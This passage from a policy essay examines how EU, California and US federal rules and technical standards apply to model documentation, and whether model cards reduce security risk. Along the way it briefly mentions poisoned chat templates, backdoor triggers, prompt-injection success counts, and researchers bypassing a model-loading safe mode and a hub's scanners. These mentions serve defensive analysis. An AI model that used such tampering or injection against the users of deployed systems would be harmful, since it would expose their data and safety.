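The AI Act's documentation rules barely cover security flaws. A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers flaws in "products with digital elements", which are commercially supplied hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It defines software as consisting of computer code. Weights are numbers that other software reads, so it is doubtful whether a repository containing only weights and a model card counts as a product. A help desk program that a company sells with a model inside it is much more clearly a product, and its manufacturer is responsible for all of it, including parts it downloaded for free.

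The Act's reporting duties were due to begin on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must send these to a national computer security team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users. Most of the other duties follow in December 2027, including the requirements for a software bill of materials covering the product's main components and a contact point for people who find flaws.

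Suppose a company sells clinics a help desk that contains the volunteer's copy, and an attacker uses a poisoned chat template to steal appointment records. The company would have to report the attack, but the volunteer would not, because the Act excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. If the help desk told a patient the wrong dose without any attack, these reporting duties would not apply to anyone.

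The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act overlap for high-risk AI systems, the AI Act's category for uses such as safety functions in regulated products. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity rules where the two sets of requirements coincide. The same amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

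### California and federal purchasing

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, about 41 times as many as the laboratory used. By the time such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report giving the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and a way to contact the developer. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers can include all of this in a model card or system card.

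California's law has no exemption for open weights, so a laboratory that released a large enough model for download would have to produce the same report as one that kept its model closed. On this point the law is stricter than Article 53, although it covers far fewer models. A firm that built on another developer's model would not have to report, even if that model had passed the threshold, because the law counts only the computing that the firm itself used.

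The federal government also asks for model cards when it buys AI models. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which directs agencies buying large language models to obtain documents from vendors, including an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. The memorandum is mainly about whether models are truthful and politically neutral, so a vendor could satisfy it with a card that barely mentioned tampering. Because the memorandum works through contracts, an agency that downloads a model for free has no vendor from which to request these documents.

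Purchasing conditions can still apply to smaller companies than either statute covers. If the firm wanted to sell its customer-service model to an agency, it would need a card, however little computing it had used. Private buyers can set such conditions too. The hospital group that took over the clinic could refuse to buy any application whose supplier did not name the model inside it and give its hash.

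### Standards from NIST, ETSI and ISO

A buyer who wants such a condition can base it on existing guidance. The US agency NIST publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes as voluntary. The paper also found no common standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model's weights. NIST's SP 800-218A, from 2024, is more relevant to model disclosures. It adapts the agency's advice on secure software development to AI models, and includes recommendations on recording where a model's components came from. In 2025 the agency began work on a proposed standard for documenting models and datasets.

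The most useful text for the clinic comes from ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025 as TS 104 223 and later turned them into a European standard, EN 304 223. Developers who follow it document security-relevant facts such as the sources of training data, the intended scope, and the ways the model is likely to fail. They also release hashes of model components so that recipients can check them. The EU's Model Documentation Form reserves this information for authorities.

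ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, and an auditor can certify that a laboratory follows it. The certificate is evidence that the laboratory has procedures for assessing risks and informing users, but certification does not test any particular model and would not cover the volunteer's copy. Another of their standards, ISO/IEC 12792, offers shared terms for describing AI systems, which could help standardise the 947 section names that Mamirov and colleagues found.

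None of these standards is compulsory for a publisher on Hugging Face. The AI Act could give a future standard more weight, because a provider that follows a European harmonised standard is presumed to meet the duties that standard covers. Harmonised standards are those prepared at the Commission's request. Until one exists for general-purpose models, providers can rely on the code of practice. A standard tied to Article 53 would help only with models whose providers have duties under that article.

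### Who owes the clinic anything

If everyone in the running example were in the EU and the laboratory had released its model under Apache 2.0 after August 2025, the AI Act would apply as follows.

| Party | What it must do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Publish a training summary and have a copyright policy | It provides a general-purpose model but qualifies for the open-source exemption |
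| Firm | Nothing | Its fine-tuning used far less than a third of the original computing |
| Volunteer | Nothing | Quantisation is not significant further training, and the upload is not commercial |
| Hugging Face | Nothing about this model | It hosts the files but did not develop the model |
| Clinic | Make sure patients know they are dealing with AI | It offers them a chatbot |

Because the firm trained on real people's conversations, it has duties under data protection law, but to its customers and not to the clinic. The clinic's own duties depend on what the help desk does. Under the 2026 amendments, a system intended only for user assistance or convenience does not perform a safety function, so a help desk for appointments is probably not high-risk on that ground. If the clinic let the help desk advise patients on doses, it might count as medical device software, and much stricter rules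 could apply.

Placing more obligations on the laboratory would not give the clinic a legal right to a refusal score for the 4-bit file on its computer. If the laboratory's licence required very large users to pay, the laboratory would lose the exemption and have to supply the Annex XII documentation. If it had used more than 10²⁵ operations, it would also have to carry out safety tests and give the results to the authorities on request. In both cases, the documents would describe the laboratory's weights, and the firm and the volunteer would still have no obligations.

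## Whether disclosure reduces risk

Even if the firm and the volunteer voluntarily published everything the clinic could want, the clinic would be safer only if it acted differently as a result. The third premise of the argument for a standard, that publishers can state facts that would let users act, therefore depends on the publisher knowing the fact and stating it truthfully, and on someone reading it and being able to act on it. If each of these four steps worked 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work about 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

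### What publishers know

Appel warns that the people who fill in a security section may lack the information they need, so their entries could be incomplete or false. The volunteer, for example, doesn't know what text the laboratory used for training, and the firm cannot report a backdoor that nobody has found.

Publishers may also know less about their base models than their cards suggest. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use models from the hub in their software. The survey asked both groups how they verify the base model they work with.

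| Method | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Tags and model cards on the hub | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Academic publications | 56.0% | 34.7% |
| Reputation of the organisation | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| Their own audit or inspection of the weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |

Most publishers in the survey rely on what someone else has written. If the laboratory's card contained a mistake, the firm might repeat it in good faith and the volunteer might copy it from the firm. The clinic would then find three cards that agreed and might mistake them for independent sources. The percentages are only a rough guide because they are self-reported and only 7% of the publishers and 5% of the users contacted took part.

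Appel's objection is weaker when the facts are easy to find out. The firm could measure refusals in an afternoon, and software can compute a hash in seconds. In a sample of more than 7,000 models, Chakraborti and colleagues found that publishers who reported test results were much more likely to document risks too. These publishers may have learned about the risks through testing, or careful publishers may be more likely both to test their models and to document risks. Publishers need to be able to answer "unknown" when they cannot find out a fact.

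### Whether publishers tell the truth

Audits of model cards reveal little about whether the disclosures are honest. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) used yes-or-no questions about whether a card covered a topic, because researchers could answer them reliably. The paper acknowledges that this method does not measure whether the information is correct.

When Ajibode and colleagues asked users to choose the three most worrying risks of reusing a model, 42.1% included performance that did not match the publisher's claims, making it the most common choice. Such a mismatch can occur even when the publisher is honest, for example if the user ran a quantised copy or asked harder questions than the publisher did.

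Chae and colleagues accept that publishers have an incentive to present their models favourably and leave out bad results, but argue that selective disclosure becomes harder to sustain when the model card, use policy and licence all have to agree. This argument is weak, because the three documents still agree if none of them mentions prompt injection. They also argue, much more convincingly, that outside audits, checks by the hub and tests by the community would produce evidence that the publisher doesn't control. Auditing three million models would cost too much, but auditing a small random sample might discourage exaggeration, much as tax audits do.

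A publisher can also mislead users without stating anything false. Chae and colleagues discuss "safetywashing", in which an organisation looks safe because it publishes measures that do little to improve safety. For example, a firm could truthfully report that its model refused 99% of requests for help with bombs, even though it gave dosing advice to anyone who asked. Chae and colleagues want disclosures to focus on substantive safety outcomes, and they designed their template to reduce the risk of safetywashing.

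Even a well-chosen measure can lose its value once publishers have a reason to score well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Hall and colleagues write that AI transparency faces this problem and that they know of no good parallel in computer security. If a hub ranked models by their results on a public refusal test, publishers could train on the test's questions. Keeping some questions secret would help, but outsiders could then check less of the result.

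These replies concern publishers who exaggerate or omit things. They offer little protection against an impostor who copies an honest publisher's card.

### Whether anybody reads the card

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), by the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, argues that compulsory disclosure often fails to inform or benefit people. Chae and colleagues summarise their case, using nutrition labels and privacy notices as examples. The drawbacks include the burden of compliance, the crowding out of more useful information, harm to competition, and greater inequality between more and less educated people.

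All of these could apply to model cards. In a ten-page card, the clinic might miss the one line that matters to it, which is that the firm does not support medical advice. The volunteer, unlike a large laboratory, can't pay someone to complete the forms. The hospital group's security officer would probably learn more from a technical card than the clinic's part-time technician would.

Chae and colleagues reply that these problems arise mainly when the law tries to inform individual consumers, whereas the readers of model cards are more sophisticated and technically capable. Ajibode and colleagues' survey partly supports this. In it, 37.5% of users called documentation critical when choosing a model, second only to model size, at 40.3%. When information was missing, users searched GitHub and research papers, asked other people, ran small experiments, or switched to a different model. One user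 wrote that they would avoid relying on a model in anything like a finished product if critical information remained uncertain.

But these users were not reading mainly for security. Only 18.9% put vulnerabilities in a model's weights or code among their three main concerns, and 11.6% did nothing to verify a model's lineage. People who answer a 15-minute survey about model documentation are also probably more interested in documentation than most users are. The reply is weakest for organisations like the clinic, whose technician has to choose a model but may never have trained or modified one.

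Even experienced users may look for test results in the wrong place. In the survey, 65.0% of publishers said they recorded test results in the README file, while 37.7% of users expected to find them in the model card. Ajibode and colleagues treat this as a mismatch, but some of it is probably confusion over names, because the README file is the model card on Hugging Face.

How documentation is presented also seems to matter. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) reports that interactive features helped participants understand a model's behaviour and what it meant for their work. The paper also cautions that documentation can prompt ethical thinking but cannot replace it.

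Hall and colleagues suggest that most people who benefit from a disclosure don't have to read it. Few people understand encryption, but everyone who uses it benefits from the experts who have examined it in public. Similarly, one researcher who disproved a claim on the volunteer's card could warn everybody who had downloaded the file. However, Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly. Researchers will certainly study a popular base model, but they may never open the volunteer's copy.

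### Whether readers can act on it

Disclosures are most useful when readers can act on them. A technician who reads that version 1.0.26 of a library fixes a flaw can install that version, but a warning that "the model may be vulnerable to attack" does not, alone, give them anything specific to do.

Short labels can change people's attitudes considerably. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Respondents rated how comfortable they would be running short programs that load a shared model. For a program using the Keras library, the average was 4.5 out of 10 with a setting called `safe_mode` turned off and 7.8 with it on. The number who worried that the model might run hidden code fell from 44 to 8. Thirty-nine said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub that scans them. The sample was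 small, and people may behave differently when they load real models.

Some of this confidence was misplaced. The researchers found ways to run code in Keras despite its safe mode. With Hugging Face's permission, they also uploaded test files that exploited flaws they had found. The hub labelled two of these files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported their format. A label such as "not scanned" would have been accurate and might have made users more careful. False reassurance could leave the clinic worse off than no information would, because the technician might skip precautions they would otherwise take.

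### Model cards and downloads

Liang and colleagues tested whether better model cards change what people do. In November 2022, they added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. They did this in two batches a week apart and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They also tracked 92 similar models whose cards they left alone, so that they could estimate the effect as

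effect = change in models with new cards − change in the other models.

Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the models without new cards, so the estimated effect was slightly negative. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval: 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is unconvincing, because the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving, and the holiday should have affected the comparison models too. The average rise across all 42 models is about 12%, and nearly all of it comes from the 16 in the second batch. The experiment provides some evidence that detailed cards attract users, but researchers should repeat it with many more models.

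Popular models tend to have longer cards. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, compared the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 models with the least downloaded four-fifths. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other. The groups overlapped substantially, and a randomly chosen popular model would have a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one only about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues stress that their results do not establish cause. A good card may attract users, but publishers may also put more work into the cards of models they expect to succeed.

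Chae and colleagues found no such relationship among the 500 most downloaded models. Downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related words per card (R² below 0.01). Wu and colleagues compared popular models with unpopular ones, so the two findings are compatible.

Download counts would not settle whether model cards improve security. Automated systems and attackers can inflate the counts. More importantly, a good security disclosure may reduce downloads. If the firm reports that 114 of 300 prompt injections succeeded, the clinic may choose another model. The disclosure would then have helped the clinic avoid a risk, even though the firm lost a user. A well-written card that attracted 29% more people to a model with a backdoor would expose more people to harm.

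Wu and colleagues studied only one feature that bears directly on security, the use of safetensors. They found it somewhat more common among the most downloaded models, but did not examine whether users of those models suffered fewer attacks.

### Help for attackers

Appel worries that a public security section could help attackers, especially with open-source models. The firm's figure for prompt injection, for example, might encourage someone to attack the clinic's help desk, and a list of defences would show them what they had to get past.

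The opposing view has a long history in computer security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew how it worked. Hall and colleagues describe how security experts came to reject "security by obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by keeping its design secret. They concede that hiding the design of an otherwise well-protected system can make an attack harder. But secrecy leaves flaws in place, gives developers who rely on it a false sense of security, and keeps outsiders from finding flaws and helping to fix them.

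The case against secrecy is even stronger for public models than for closed ones, because an attacker who has the firm's weights can run the same 300 prompt injections themselves. Leaving the result off the card would delay the attacker by an afternoon at most, and the clinic would lose a warning. Some details deserve more caution. The firm can publish how often attacks succeeded without publishing the prompts. It should also think carefully before describing its training conversations in detail, because the details could help someone work out whose messages they were.

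Public models are harder to repair than ordinary software because nobody can correct every copy. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI has more in common with biosecurity, where vulnerabilities are also hard to fix. This difficulty is a good reason to delay publishing a backdoor's trigger, but not to hide the file format or the name of the base model, which give an attacker little help.

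Hall and colleagues also give an example of specific disclosures changing behaviour. Organisations used to publish supposedly anonymous records, such as the viewing histories of Netflix customers, although some researchers had long doubted that the anonymisation methods were safe. Attitudes changed after researchers showed that they could identify people in the data. This suggests that the firm's count of successful attacks would do more good than a general warning, but it is only one case and concerns published attacks rather than routine documentation.

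If attackers read security sections carefully and users ignore them, disclosure could do more harm than good. Publishers should therefore put necessary warnings where users will see them.

### The cost for small publishers

In Ajibode and colleagues' survey of publishers, 64.1% said that time pressure often or always prevented complete documentation, while 38.5% said the same of technical complexity and 12.8% of competition. Only 22.0% said they fully documented more than four-fifths of their models. These answers conflict with Chae and colleagues' description of the burden of disclosure as minimal.

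The survey also casts doubt on the argument's fourth premise, that information is missing because there is no common standard. Only 28.2% of publishers said that the lack of a clear standard often or always held them back. A standard might save some time by settling what to include, but if it required many new tests, it would make the most common problem worse.

Most publishers do this work alone. Chakraborti and colleagues found that individual accounts had uploaded more than 86% of the models that seemed ready to use. Liang and colleagues needed 40 minutes per card. At that rate, documenting the roughly 2,500 models added to the hub each day would take nearly 1,700 hours, mostly for models with few users. If a hub made all of this compulsory, some volunteers would paste in standard text and others would stop uploading. The clinic might then find no copy small enough for its computer, or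 might find one on a hub with no rules.

Chae and colleagues suggest that requirements should increase with a model's capability and risk. They also favour "nudging", or giving readers only as much detail as they need to notice a problem. Their approach would spare most hobbyists, but it could also exempt the volunteer whose copy the clinic uses. Automating part of the documentation would help more. Ajibode and colleagues recommend generating it from training scripts and configuration files, so that a volunteer would only have to add what software cannot extract.

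### How to measure the effect

None of these studies measured whether better documentation leads to fewer compromised computers, stolen records or harmful answers. Both Appel and Chae et al. leave the effectiveness of their proposals to future research and suggest ways to study it.

Appel proposes working with organisations that build machine-learning systems. Each organisation would require some of its employees to complete the new security section. It should choose them at random, because volunteers might already care more about security. Testers would then launch the same attacks on systems documented with and without the section, and compare how often the attacks succeeded. The testers should not know which systems were documented with it.

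Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose attacks succeed against 40% of ordinary systems and the new section reduces this to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

systems in each group. Running hundreds of attacks on ten systems would not be a substitute, because one careless developer could account for many of the successes. Few organisations build 700 systems, so several would have to take part.

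Appel expects the section to work by making developers think about security while they write it. This could reduce risk even if no user reads the section, so the trial would not test the third premise, and its success would not show that the clinic benefits from reading the firm's card.

Chae and colleagues suggest following models over time to see whether those with more complete documentation, policies and licences are misused less. They acknowledge that causation would be hard to establish. Careful publishers may both write better cards and release safer models, and nobody can observe most uses of a downloaded model. Misuse is also a different problem from the clinic's, which is that somebody may have tampered with its model.

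Their other suggestion, controlled experiments on how developers behave, is more promising. Researchers could give several hundred technicians the same shortlist of ten models, three of which had a harmless planted fault, such as an altered chat template. A random half of the technicians would see ordinary model cards, and the rest would see cards with the proposed security fields. The researchers would record who opened the fields, who noticed the faults and who installed a faulty model anyway. If many technicians read the warning but still installed the model, adding more fields to the card would not help them.
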